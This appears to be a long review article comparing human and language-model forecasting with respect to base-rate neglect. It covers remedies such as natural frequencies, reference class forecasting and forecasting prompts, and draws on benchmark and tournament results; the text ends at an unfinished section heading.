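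Giving the models all the headlines since the question opened, instead of only the latest one, did not consistently increase their agreement with the crowd. It should have, because the crowd had seen everything published in that time. The two larger models did worse with all the headlines, and became more likely to revise a forecast when the crowd had left its own unchanged. In the up-or-down version, the Qwen 7B reasoning model answered "up" in 221 such cases with one headline and 278 with all of them. This could be the dilution effect, or the model could be counting several reports of one development as separate evidence. The data don't distinguish these explanations.

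Adding the crowd's own forecast to the prompt made no measurable difference either, even though it gave these small models a good estimate that they didn't have to find themselves.

None of this is base-rate neglect in the strict sense. A revision that is too small is a case of the conservatism described earlier.

### When news helps and when it harms

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) compared models' forecasts with what happened. They took 150 questions dating from January to July 2025, 25 in each of six subjects, from Metaculus and from prediction markets, where people bet on events. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each question twice, once from the question alone and once with up to ten news extracts published before the question opened. Newer models have since replaced all four.

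| Subject | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

The figures are averages over the four models. Across all subjects, the models were right 64% of the time without news and 62% with it. With news, GPT-5 improved from 63% to 66%, while the other three got worse by 2 to 4 points. A single question changes one model's accuracy in a subject by 4 percentage points, so the differences between subjects are rough.

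Some of the Brier scores that Karkar and Chopra report can't be right. GPT-4.1 was correct on 88% of the geopolitical questions without news, yet its Brier score there was 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its yes-or-no answers, the score could not have been worse than 0.34. This is probably because the prompt asked for a "confidence" without saying whether this meant confidence in "yes" or in the answer given. A confident and correct "no" could then have been scored as a confident "yes".

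The cases in which news turned a right answer into a wrong one are more useful here, because they involve different errors. One question was whether the United States would impose tariffs above 150% on China by the end of June. Without news, the model answered "no" with 85% confidence, citing precedent. After reading headlines that such tariffs were "likely", it answered "yes" with 65% confidence. Raising the probability of tariffs from 15% to 65% implies a likelihood ratio of about 10 for the headlines, which is high for reports of something that governments often threaten and don't do. Karkar and Chopra call this overweighting rumors. The model may have given the base rate its full weight and still gone wrong by overestimating the strength of the evidence.

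The example of recency bias is less convincing. The question was whether the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would be above 6,050 on June 13. Headlines about record highs raised the model's forecast from 34% to 54%, and the index fell short. But an event with a 54% chance should fail to happen almost half the time, so one such outcome doesn't show that the model overreacted.

In the last case, the news led the model to misinterpret the question, which was whether "MATS applications" would open in March. The model first took MATS to be an academic program that had opened applications each March, and correctly answered "yes". The news extracts were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model switched to "no" because registration for the show opens months earlier. Telling the model to rely more on the base rate would not have helped, because it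 had replaced a good reference class with an irrelevant one.

### Forecasts at higher reasoning effort

The best evidence on reasoning effort comes from a tournament that Metaculus ran between January and April 2026 for bots, programs that search for news, pass it to one or more language models and submit a forecast. Metaculus entered 65 of its own bots, all with the same prompt but with different models or search tools. Eight models ran at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the version with more reasoning won in all eight pairs. The probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 256 if the setting made no difference and the pairs were independent, but they were not fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions.

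GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points per question at high effort and 4.6 at the standard setting. The gap was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (8.9 against 6.2) and GPT-5.2 (8.6 against 6.5). Metaculus calculates these points from the logarithm of the probability a bot gave to the actual outcome, compared with the other bots. GPT-5.1's 6.7-point lead at high effort is roughly equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 53.5% when the standard setting gave it 50%.

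Metaculus set the effort level in advance, so question difficulty can't explain the difference. The result is consistent with the button game, where more reasoning helped models that had new evidence. But it doesn't show that longer reasoning improves the use of base rates. Every bot's prompt included the statement that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, which may have kept the bots from giving too much weight to the details of each question. Nobody has published the same comparison without that statement.

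### Bots and professional forecasters

The bots' accuracy has improved quickly. Each season, Metaculus compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters chosen for their record on the site. The bots trailed by 20.0 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for summer 2026, which is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). The professionals still did better individually, and four of the ten beat every bot.

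In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that it was the first time an AI had won. The Cup is a weaker test than the team comparison. It has only about fifty questions, as the blogger Scott Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so luck matters a good deal. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such contests to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen, a company whose bot came third in the spring Cup.

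A separate test, ForecastBench, gives a similar result. It compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced the finding in July in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

These results provide little evidence about how well bots revise their forecasts, because Metaculus does not require updates in its regular bot tournaments.

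### Do the bots use base rates?

De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage over people is speed, which lets it ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates where a person would rely on judgment. That is plausible, but Metaculus' surveys of bot builders give inconsistent evidence on whether this makes bots more accurate. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that in fall 2025, prizewinners who said their bots calculated base rates explicitly and rigorously tended to score higher than other prizewinners (a correlation of 0.38). In spring 2026, the correlation was 0.02 across 41 bots, according to Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*.

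The fall result covered only winners and was one of many that Metaculus checked, so it could easily be chance. The spring result doesn't show that base rates are useless, because a strong model may look up the historical frequency without being told to. In that case, bots with and without an explicit step for doing so would both be using base rates.

Comparing bots with a simple rule would be more informative, but Metaculus's points only compare forecasters with one another. About 70% of questions on Metaculus's main site have turned out "no", as did 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament. A bot that knew only the site's history and answered 30% every time would have had a Brier score of roughly 0.22 on the tournament questions, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Even this very crude base rate would have gained the bot almost 6 points per question on Metaculus's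 scale, not much less than GPT-5.1 gained from higher effort.

ForecastBench allows a harder comparison because it shows forecasters the current market price on some questions. *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none demonstrably beat it. A market price isn't a base rate, though, because traders have already taken the news into account. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI that follows markets will also follow their overreactions, and describes a case where superforecasters ignored the excitement about an interest-rate decision and were right. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, chose this single example itself.

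### Why average accuracy says little about rare events

High average accuracy makes gross neglect unlikely on questions with plenty of history. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from long-running records such as economic statistics and share prices, where past frequencies are easy to find. On average, a wrong probability raises the Brier score by the square of its distance from the correct one. If a model answered 50% on a tenth of the questions when the correct probability was 1%, each of those questions would add about 0.24, making its overall score 0.024 worse. That is more than the gap of 0.02 between the best AI and superforecasters in October 2025, so a model that made this error could hardly have come that close.

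Smaller errors about rare events barely affect the score. A model that forecasts 5% when the correct probability is 1% overestimates the risk fivefold, but this adds only 0.0016 to its score on each of those questions. If they again made up a tenth of the test, the error would add 0.00016 to the overall score. But the difference between 1% and 5% could matter more than anything else in the forecast to someone deciding whether to insure against a disaster.

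Bots that match professional forecasters can still be wrong, because professionals can be wrong too, especially about events without precedent. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics, during 2026. AI did solve one. A single miss at 5% proves little, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. No AI had solved such a problem before, so giving more weight to the historical frequency would have made this forecast worse.

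## Remedies tested on people

The best-tested remedy for base-rate neglect is to restate the percentages in a problem as counts of cases. Psychologists have also taught people to restate problems this way themselves, trained forecasters to look up how similar cases turned out, and asked people to argue against their own first answers. The evidence is much stronger for some of these remedies than for others, and several don't help someone who doesn't know the base rate.

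### Natural frequencies

The earlier screening problem, with a base rate of 1%, can be restated in counts. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 people without the disease, 99 test positive. How many of the people who test positive have the disease? Finding the answer, 9 out of 108 or 8.3%, takes one addition and one division.

Psychologists call such counts *natural frequencies*, because they are what someone would get by following a single group of people and recording what happened to each. A problem can use whole numbers and still require the reader to bring in the base rate and multiply. This happens when it says that 90 of every 100 sick people and 10 of every 100 healthy people test positive, because the two hundreds are separate groups. Natural frequencies already include the base rate; there are only 9 true positives, for example, because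 only 10 people are sick.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) point out in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* that someone who works from natural frequencies can ignore the base rate and still get the right answer, because they need only the 9 and the 99. A correct answer in this format therefore doesn't show that a person has learned to give base rates more weight.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested natural frequencies on 60 students in Salzburg who didn't know Bayes' rule. The students solved 15 problems, including the cab problem, each in two versions a week apart. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the exact result, allowing for rounding, and the student's written working showed a valid method. With percentages, 16% of answers were correct, and with natural frequencies 46% were. When shortened problems gave only the true positives and the total positives, 28%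 of answers were correct with percentages and 50% with natural frequencies.

Participants' written working also shows how they went wrong. In the standard percentage version, 99 of 433 answers (23%) were within five points of the hit rate, as expected from someone who neglects the base rate. With natural frequencies, 55 of 445 answers (12%) were that close. For another 39 answers in the percentage version, participants multiplied the base rate by the hit rate and stopped there. In the screening problem that gives 0.9%, which is far too low. This method uses the base rate but leaves out the healthy people who test positive, so a wrong answer to a problem like this isn't always a case of base-rate neglect.

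Later experiments found gains in people with more training. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) cite a test of physicians, *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* tested medical students, and *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* tested managers. But the size of the gain varies a lot. The results Barbey and Sloman (2007) collected in *Base-rate respect* include a very large gain found by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby and a small, statistically nonsignificant one found by Jonathan Evans and colleagues.

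| People tested | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Salzburg students | 16% | 46% |
| Physicians | 10% | 46% |
| Medical students | 7% | 45% |
| Managers | 20% | 39% |
| Cosmides and Tooby's participants | 12% | 72% |
| Evans and colleagues' participants | 24% | 35% |

The most thorough summary is a meta-analysis of 35 papers by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017). It estimated that, without diagrams or other aids, 4% of people solve a Bayesian reasoning problem stated in percentages and 24% solve one stated in natural frequencies, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). In the separate experiments, the share of people who solved problems in natural frequencies ranged from 2% to 90%.

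Even after a sixfold improvement, three quarters of people still get the wrong answer. To find out why, Weber and colleagues worded their questions so that people could answer with either counts or percentages, and asked them to write down their calculations. Many people who received counts converted them to percentages and then got the harder calculation wrong. In one problem, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle marks, and so do 190 of the others. The share of people with needle marks who are addicted is therefore 10 out of 200, or 5%. Someone who converts these figures has to work with 0.01%, 100% and 0.19% instead.

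Weber and colleagues attribute this partly to schooling. German textbooks often use probabilities to solve problems stated in counts, and students may suspect that counting isn't proper mathematics. According to *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, the count format also helped only when the answer took a single mental step and the question asked for the same kind of number that the problem gave.

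### Why counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage give two reasons for the effect. One is that the calculation is shorter, which nobody disputes. The other is that people evolved to learn about risks by encountering cases one at a time, so they have mental procedures for counts but not for percentages, which came into common use only in the 19th century.

Barbey and Sloman think that counts help because they make it easy to see how the groups fit inside one another. The 9 true positives are part of the 108 people who test positive, who are part of the 1,000 people tested. If this is right, a problem stated in probabilities should become easier when it makes these relationships clear, and counts that obscure them should not help.

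Experiments that Barbey and Sloman review support both predictions. Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez (2001) described a single patient who had "4 chances out of 100" of an infection, 3 of which went with a positive test. When they asked for the probability of infection after a positive test, 8% of people answered correctly. When they asked first for the chances of a positive test and then for how many of those went with the infection, 43% did. In a version about groups of people, the same change of question raised the share of correct answers from 18% to 58%. But when the counts came from unconnected samples, nobody answered correctly. In another experiment, Sloman and colleagues added a diagram of nested circles to a problem stated in percentages, and 48% of 25 people solved it.

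A defender of the evolutionary account can call the "chances" natural frequencies under another name, because they are the same whole numbers, divided up in the same way. The circles are harder to explain away, although 25 people is a small sample. In an early report of their meta-analysis, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, McDowell and Jacobs (2016) also found that the advantage of counts shrank when both versions of a problem came with a picture.

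Barbey and Sloman cite further evidence against a special mental procedure that runs automatically on counts. Gary Brase and colleagues found that people did better in these experiments when they attended more selective universities and when the researchers paid them. This suggests that ability and effort still matter when the numbers are given as counts.

In replying to their critics, Barbey and Sloman report general agreement that showing how the groups are related reduces base-rate neglect. There was much less agreement with their claim that neglect comes from one system of reasoning and its correction from another. The dispute makes little practical difference for patients, since either side would give them the counts, 9 and 99. It matters more for language models, which did not evolve as humans did, so the evolutionary argument gives no reason to expect counts to help them.

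Both accounts assume somebody knows the numbers. Nobody can fully restate the engineer-lawyer problem in counts, because nobody has counted how many engineers and how many lawyers are careful men who like sailing and mathematical puzzles. Using counts also doesn't correct a wrong base rate, such as a whole town's rate applied to patients at a specialist clinic.

### Teaching people to make the counts

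Most real test results and risk figures come as percentages, so the format helps in practice only if someone converts them. For *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours*, Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer (2001) wrote a computer tutorial to teach people how. Some learned to start from an imaginary population, say 1,000 people, and divide it in a tree or a grid until they had the counts they needed. Others learned to put the percentages into Bayes' rule. Both groups were tested on problems that gave percentages.

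Both kinds of training carried over to new problems about equally well, but people who had learned to make counts improved more at first and kept more of the improvement when Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer tested them again weeks later. This is plausible because a person can rebuild the whole method from remembering only "imagine 1,000 people", but will probably get a half-remembered formula wrong.

The same training seems to work on professionals. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynecologists could work out what a positive mammogram means from the usual percentages, and 87% could after learning to translate the percentages into natural frequencies. Because the same doctors were tested before and after, some of the gain may come from practice with the problem. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* mentions a study by David Mandel in which brief instruction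 with trees of counts made intelligence analysts' probability estimates more internally consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

All these studies tested transfer only to other problems that state the base rate, the hit rate and the false-positive rate, which makes it nearly obvious that a calculation is needed. They give little reason to think that a trained person reading a description like Tom W.'s would ask how many students are in each field.

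### The Good Judgment Project's course

A short course for forecasters comes closer to testing that. The Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, took part in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. It randomly assigned some volunteers to take a training module of less than an hour. The module taught them to look for comparison classes and start from how often similar events happen. It also taught them to gather information efficiently, average several estimates, revise their forecasts as news arrived, and review past mistakes.

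Welton Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, report that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than untrained forecasters' scores. An improvement of that size would lower a score of 0.200 to between 0.188 and 0.178. The gain is modest but notable for training that took less than an hour. It appeared in all four years, on questions about real events for which forecasters had to find any base rates themselves, and it lasted through months of forecasting after each session.

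No one knows how much of the gain came from teaching base rates, because everyone who took the course learned all the advice at once. Forecasters who mentioned comparison classes when explaining their forecasts tended to be more accurate, but this may be because good forecasters are more likely to mention them. Chang and colleagues say that future work should find out which parts of the course helped.

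Other parts of the course could easily have produced an improvement of this size. A forecaster who says 90% about events that happen 70% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.25. If the course only made this forecaster more cautious, so that they said 80% instead, the score would fall to 0.22, a 12% improvement, even if they never considered base rates. Testing a version of the course without comparison classes would show how much those classes contribute.

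### Reference class forecasting

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, describe how a group of experts overlooked a base rate that one of them knew. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum about judgment and decision-making. Everyone estimated that the work would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a curriculum expert on the team how long comparable teams had taken. The expert replied that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later.

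Kahneman and Lovallo call the first estimate an *inside view* because it came from the plan and the obstacles the team could foresee. An *outside view* ignores the details of the project and starts from what happened to similar ones. The expert already had the facts for an outside view, but his first estimate was as optimistic as everyone else's.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called *reference class forecasting*. He describes an early use of it, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh, in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). The planners expected the line to cost £255 million before any allowance for overruns. The procedure has three steps:

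1. Choose a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to be informative. For the tram, this was a set of rail projects.
2. Find the distribution of their outcomes. Half of the rail projects had cost at least 40% more than planned, and a fifth had cost at least 57% more.
3. Place the new project in that distribution. For an even chance of staying within budget, the city needed to add 40%, which made £357 million. For an 80% chance it needed to add 57%, which made £400 million.

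The planners' own allowance had raised their total to only about £320 million. Nobody can say how accurate the new forecast was, because Edinburgh never built that line as planned. It opened a single, shorter line in 2014 for £776 million.

The British government made such additions part of its guidance for transport projects in 2004, and other governments have used the method since. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared it with common forecasting methods on data from real projects and found it the most accurate for both cost and time (*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, 2016). But Tim Neerup Themsen studied its use on a very large public project in Denmark and concluded that it was inaccurate (*The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, 2019).

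These findings are compatible because a firm with records of many similar buildings can form a good reference class, while a country may build only one project of a certain kind in a generation. Cost forecasts also differ from most others because planners sometimes deliberately underestimate to get a project approved. Adding 57% to the estimate corrects for that as well as for honest optimism, so a more accurate budget doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's judgment has improved. Planners who expect the addition could even make their first estimate lower.

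The procedure can also rely too much on the base rate, because once the planners have chosen a class, the details of the project hardly affect the answer. This does little harm when the details are of little use for predicting the outcome. But if the same contractor has just built a nearly identical line on budget, the new line probably doesn't need an extra 57%.

In *Robust Analogizing and the Outside View* (2012), Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer tested a way of keeping some of the details of a case when forecasting. The forecaster lists several past cases, rates how similar each is to the new one, and averages their outcomes, giving more weight to the more similar cases. In one study, private equity investors expected a current deal to earn more than the comparable past deals they could recall. In another, on the box-office revenues of films, the weighted average gave better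 forecasts than either a single comparison or a plain average of the whole class, which is the simplest form of reference class forecasting.

Weighting past cases by similarity brings back some of the original risk, since judging by resemblance is what misled people about Tom W. But the forecaster is now comparing the case with past cases whose outcomes are recorded, so even poorly chosen weights give an estimate within the range of past outcomes. If people recall only the successes, the average will be too high no matter how carefully they weight the cases.

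### Warnings and considering the opposite

The simplest remedy is to tell people about a bias and ask them to avoid it. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) tested this in *Considering the Opposite*, using people with strong views on the death penalty. Such people usually find more faults in a study that contradicts their view than in one that supports it. Asking them to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference, but the bias disappeared when the researchers asked them whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed the other way.

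That experiment was about one-sided judgments of evidence and had no base rate. Simple warnings look unpromising for base rates, since telling Obrecht and Chesney's students why the base rate was relevant produced no measurable improvement. In *Focusing Techniques*, Baruch Fischhoff and Maya Bar-Hillel (1984) found that drawing people's attention to a piece of information made them use it more, even in problems where it didn't deserve more weight.

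Considering the opposite might help a little more, because a doctor who asks why a patient with a positive test might be healthy may think of false positives. But it gives the doctor no reason to make a larger correction when the disease is rarer. Suppose that it lowers the answer of someone who ignores base rates from 90% to 70%:

| Base rate | Correct answer | Error at 90% | Error at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
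| 1% | 8.3% | 82 points too high | 62 points too high |
| 10% | 50% | 40 points too high | 20 points too high |
| 30% | 79.4% | 11 points too high | 9 points too low |

The average error falls, but the person still neglects the base rate completely, giving the same answer whatever it is. If an experiment used only rare diseases, answers would become more accurate, and researchers could easily mistake this for better use of base rates.

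### Ranking the remedies

The remedies below are ranked by the strength of the evidence that they correct how people use base rates. The forecasting course comes third because its effect on the use of base rates is unknown. It would rank higher on evidence of better forecasts in general, because it is the only remedy that researchers have tested with random assignment on a large number of real events.

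| Remedy | Evidence | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Natural frequencies | Dozens of experiments, with large but variable gains | Someone knows the base rate and the strength of the evidence, and restates them as counts from one group |
| 2. Training in making counts | A few experiments, with gains that last for weeks | The person recognizes that the problem calls for a calculation |
| 3. The forecasting course | Random assignment over four years, with gains of 6% to 11% | The forecaster can find a suitable class of past events |
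| 4. Reference class forecasting | Comparisons on past projects, with mixed results | There are records of enough similar cases, including the failures |
| 5. Considering the opposite | Good for one-sided judgments, little on base rates | The first answer is too extreme |
| 6. Warnings about bias | Little or no effect in most tests | The person already knows what to do differently |

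## The same remedies given to models as instructions or training

Anyone can try most of the human remedies on a model by adding a sentence or two to the prompt. Developers can also train a model on how past events turned out, which is closer to giving a person years of feedback. These instructions have changed forecasts only slightly, and a few have made them worse. Training has helped much more, but on one narrow kind of forecast.

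### Thirty-eight prompts

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of instructions. It compared 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B, none of which is a reasoning model. The study involved Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who led the Good Judgment Project. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. One asked whether X would declare bankruptcy that year, and another whether a French airport would be warmer a week later.

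A plain prompt asked only for a probability, and the other 37 added to it or reworded it. The prompts supplied no news, so the models had to recall or guess any base rate. The "base rate first" prompt asked for "the historical frequency of similar events" and told the model to start there, then adjust for the details of the case. Another asked, "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?"

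The prompt to start with the base rate lowered the Brier score by 0.011 compared with the plain prompt, and the question about 100 cases lowered it by 0.014. The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so these are improvements of roughly 5% and 6%. The Good Judgment Project's course improved people's scores by a similar amount, 6% to 11%, but the evidence for the prompts is much weaker.

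With 37 prompts to compare, about two should pass the usual significance test by luck, so Schoenegger and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. In their main analysis, which allowed for the same questions and models recurring under every prompt, neither improvement remained significant after this correction, though both did in a simpler analysis that treated every forecast as independent. The main analysis is more trustworthy because 390 forecasts on 100 questions contain much less information than 390 forecasts on separate questions. Its published *p*-values seem to include the correction twice, but applying it once still gives *p* = 0.13 for the 100 cases and *p* = 0.25 for base rate first.

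Even if the gains are real, they may not come from finding good base rates. Both prompts lowered the average forecast from 45% to 43%. If 35% of the questions resolved "yes", subtracting 2.5 points from every forecast would have improved the score by 0.0045, about two fifths of the gain from the base-rate-first prompt, without considering which past events were comparable. The instruction was also of little use on some questions. For example, the base rate for whether a day will be warmer than the same day a week earlier is close to 50%, which a model with no information would probably answer.

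### The human remedies as prompts

Many of the other prompts resemble remedies that psychologists have tried on people. The table shows how each changed the Brier score in the main analysis. A negative number means better forecasts.

| Remedy for people | Similar instruction to a model | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | Say how many of 100 similar cases would end this way | −0.014 |
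| Outside view | Start from the historical frequency | −0.011 |
| Outside view | Weigh several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Comparison with past cases | Consider how a similar event unfolded | −0.002 |
| Considering the opposite | List reasons for and against | −0.009 |
| Considering the opposite | Imagine that the event happened, then that it didn't | −0.008 |
| Warning about bias | Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 |
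| Warning about bias | Don't let initial values influence you | +0.001 |
| Training in Bayes' rule | State a prior and update it | +0.030 |

Only the last of these effects is statistically significant. The order looks a lot like the ranking for people, with counts at the top and warnings near the bottom, but each estimate has a standard error of about 0.005, so most of the differences between rows could be due to chance.

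The warning about overconfidence appears to have had almost no effect. Forecasts were on average 13.4 percentage points away from 50% with the plain prompt and 13.7 points away with the warning. If the warning had worked, they should have moved closer to 50%. Warnings have not helped people much either.

The question about 100 cases asks the model to imagine a group of similar cases and guess how they ended, which is much closer to taking an outside view than to using natural frequencies. Schoenegger and colleagues cite Gigerenzer and Hoffrage as its source, but natural frequencies are counts that someone has already worked out, and this prompt provides none. A true test would restate a problem's numbers as counts, but current models already solve such problems almost perfectly when the numbers are clearly presented.

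The prompt about a similar event is also a weak version of the remedy used with people, Lovallo and colleagues' similarity-weighted average of several past cases. The models had to recall only one past event from memory and consider how it unfolded.

### Why the Bayesian instruction may have backfired

The Bayesian prompt raised the Brier score by 0.030, enough to erase most of the models' lead over someone who answers 50% every time. This is surprising because the prompt begins almost exactly like the base-rate-first prompt, by asking for a prior "based on historical data or general knowledge". But it then asks for a new probability after "each new piece of information", instead of the single adjustment in the base-rate-first prompt, so the repeated updates probably cause the harm.

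Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without being able to reason that way. That is plausible for models of 2024, but it doesn't explain what went wrong. The models may have counted the same evidence more than once. The prompt contained no news, so they had to come up with the pieces of information themselves, and these could easily overlap.

Suppose an event has a base rate of 20% and a model lists three considerations in its favor, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If all three restate the same fact, the correct answer is 33%, but a model that updates three times will answer 67%. On average, this mistake adds 0.11 to the Brier score for that question. If it happened on a quarter of the questions, the overall score would rise by 0.028, almost exactly the observed harm.

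The forecasts are consistent with this explanation. They were on average 19.9 points away from 50%, further than under any other prompt. But more extreme forecasts are not always worse. Asking the models to reason step by step also moved their forecasts further from 50%, to 17.2 points away, and if anything improved the score. Researchers could find out where the Bayesian answers went wrong by scoring the priors that the models wrote down. If the priors scored better than the final forecasts, that would mean the updates made the forecasts worse, whereas equally poor scores would mean the models had started from poor base rates.

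Two other prompts did similar harm. One asked the models for five candidate answers and then for the "most promising" one, which raised the score by 0.033. The other, written by experienced forecasters, asked for odds on the event, two or three related statements, new odds if each statement were true, and then a final estimate. It raised the score by 0.023 in a second study. Like the Bayesian prompt, both make a model produce several estimates and then settle on one. In Jhang's experiments with posed problems, asking for five weighted estimates was also harmful, doubling the error. The prompt about several reference classes also required multiple estimates but did no measurable harm, perhaps because each had to come from a group of past events.

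### Longer prompts and early reasoning models

In their second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts and added two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Combining the base-rate-first prompt with step-by-step reasoning left the Brier score unchanged to three decimal places. Combining the base-rate-first prompt with the question about 100 cases lowered the average forecast to 38% but improved the score by only 0.004. A prompt containing all the promising ideas from research on people improved the score by 0.009. None of the study's 18 prompts reliably improved forecasts, and the researchers say the results were much the same when they included reasoning models.

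This result is stronger evidence against a large effect than it might seem, because the combined prompts should have had an advantage. Schoenegger and colleagues had picked the ingredients that did well on a set of 100 questions, and the second study reused those questions.

All six models are now old, so these results may not hold for the reasoning models of late 2026. A newer model might follow the Bayesian instruction competently. It might also gain nothing from being told to start with the base rate, because it would already look for a historical frequency.

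Instructions worked better on posed problems, where the prompt included the base rate, than on forecasts. The word "compute" got GPT-4o to use the base rate in Li and Rui's test with Jason, and asking models to work through the arithmetic removed most of their errors in Jhang's stories. For the forecasts, the models had neither a base rate nor a measure of how strong the evidence was, and an instruction can't supply either.

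### A Bayesian instruction in medical cases

A shorter Bayesian prompt changed models' medical judgments substantially, but it is unclear whether it improved them. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) described patients to four model setups and asked for the probability of structural heart disease, diabetes, fever or, for crying infants, colic. They mainly tested whether the models' decisions fitted their stated probabilities. As part of this, they checked how much the probabilities changed with the wording of the prompt.

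One version told the models to use "proper Bayesian reasoning" by considering how common the condition was in the general population and then updating on the evidence. Another told them only that squared error would determine the score. A model that already reports its honest probability has no reason to change it in response, so any change mostly shows how sensitive the model is to wording. The table gives typical differences in percentage points, averaged over the four conditions.

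| Model | Between repeated runs | After mentioning squared error | After the Bayesian instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 | 10.8 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 7.0 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 20.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 | 21.8 | 26.6 |

For GPT-5 at high effort and DeepSeek R1, the Bayesian instruction moved answers about twice as far as the mention of squared error did. Most of the change in Llama's answers may come from its sensitivity to any new wording. The prompts also required an answer of exactly two lines, so Llama, which is not a reasoning model, had no room to write out a calculation.

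These figures measure how much the answers changed, not whether they became more accurate. An answer that moves from 60% to 40% has improved if the correct probability is 30% and worsened if it is 70%.

There is also reason to expect harm, because the instruction names the wrong reference class for some of these patients. The heart cases come from a hospital's records of patients who had both an electrocardiogram and an ultrasound scan of the heart. Doctors tend to order such scans when they suspect a problem, so heart disease should be much more common among these patients than in the general population. A model that follows the instruction perfectly would make the same mistake as a doctor who applies a whole town's rate to patients at a specialist clinic.

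### Telling a model to be rational

A prompt can tell a model what kind of reasoner to be instead of describing a method. *Behavioral Economics of AI* tested this by telling models to think of themselves as rational investors who make decisions by expected utility, a standard theory of choice under risk. The instruction made answers somewhat more rational on questions about both choices and beliefs. Prompts that combined it with useful information did not reduce bias.

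Expected utility is a rule for choosing once someone has probabilities, not for estimating them, so the role can't have taught the models how to weigh evidence. It may just have encouraged them to calculate. The models were more likely to describe their thinking as analytical after reading the role, but a model's description of its own reasoning is weak evidence of what it did. In Schoenegger and colleagues' forecasting study, telling models that they were highly accurate superforecasters improved the score by only 0.001.

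The choice of model mattered much more than the role. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions about beliefs correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. On questions about preferences, however, larger and newer models gave more human-like, less rational answers. The paper's question on base-rate neglect contains no base rate, so none of these results measures neglect directly.

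One of the paper's other tasks comes closer. The models saw a series of numbers that tends to drift back toward its long-run average, and had to forecast the next values. For such a series, the best forecast of the next value is

average + ρ × (latest value − average)

where ρ, the persistence, is between 0 and 1. If the average is 50, the latest value is 70 and ρ is 0.5, the forecast should be 60. Someone who believes that ρ is 0.8 will say 66. That person gives the latest value too much weight and the long-run average too little, much as someone who neglects a base rate lets the case at hand outweigh the history. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash all overestimated the persistence, while larger models came close to the true value.

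### The outside view in a forecasting system

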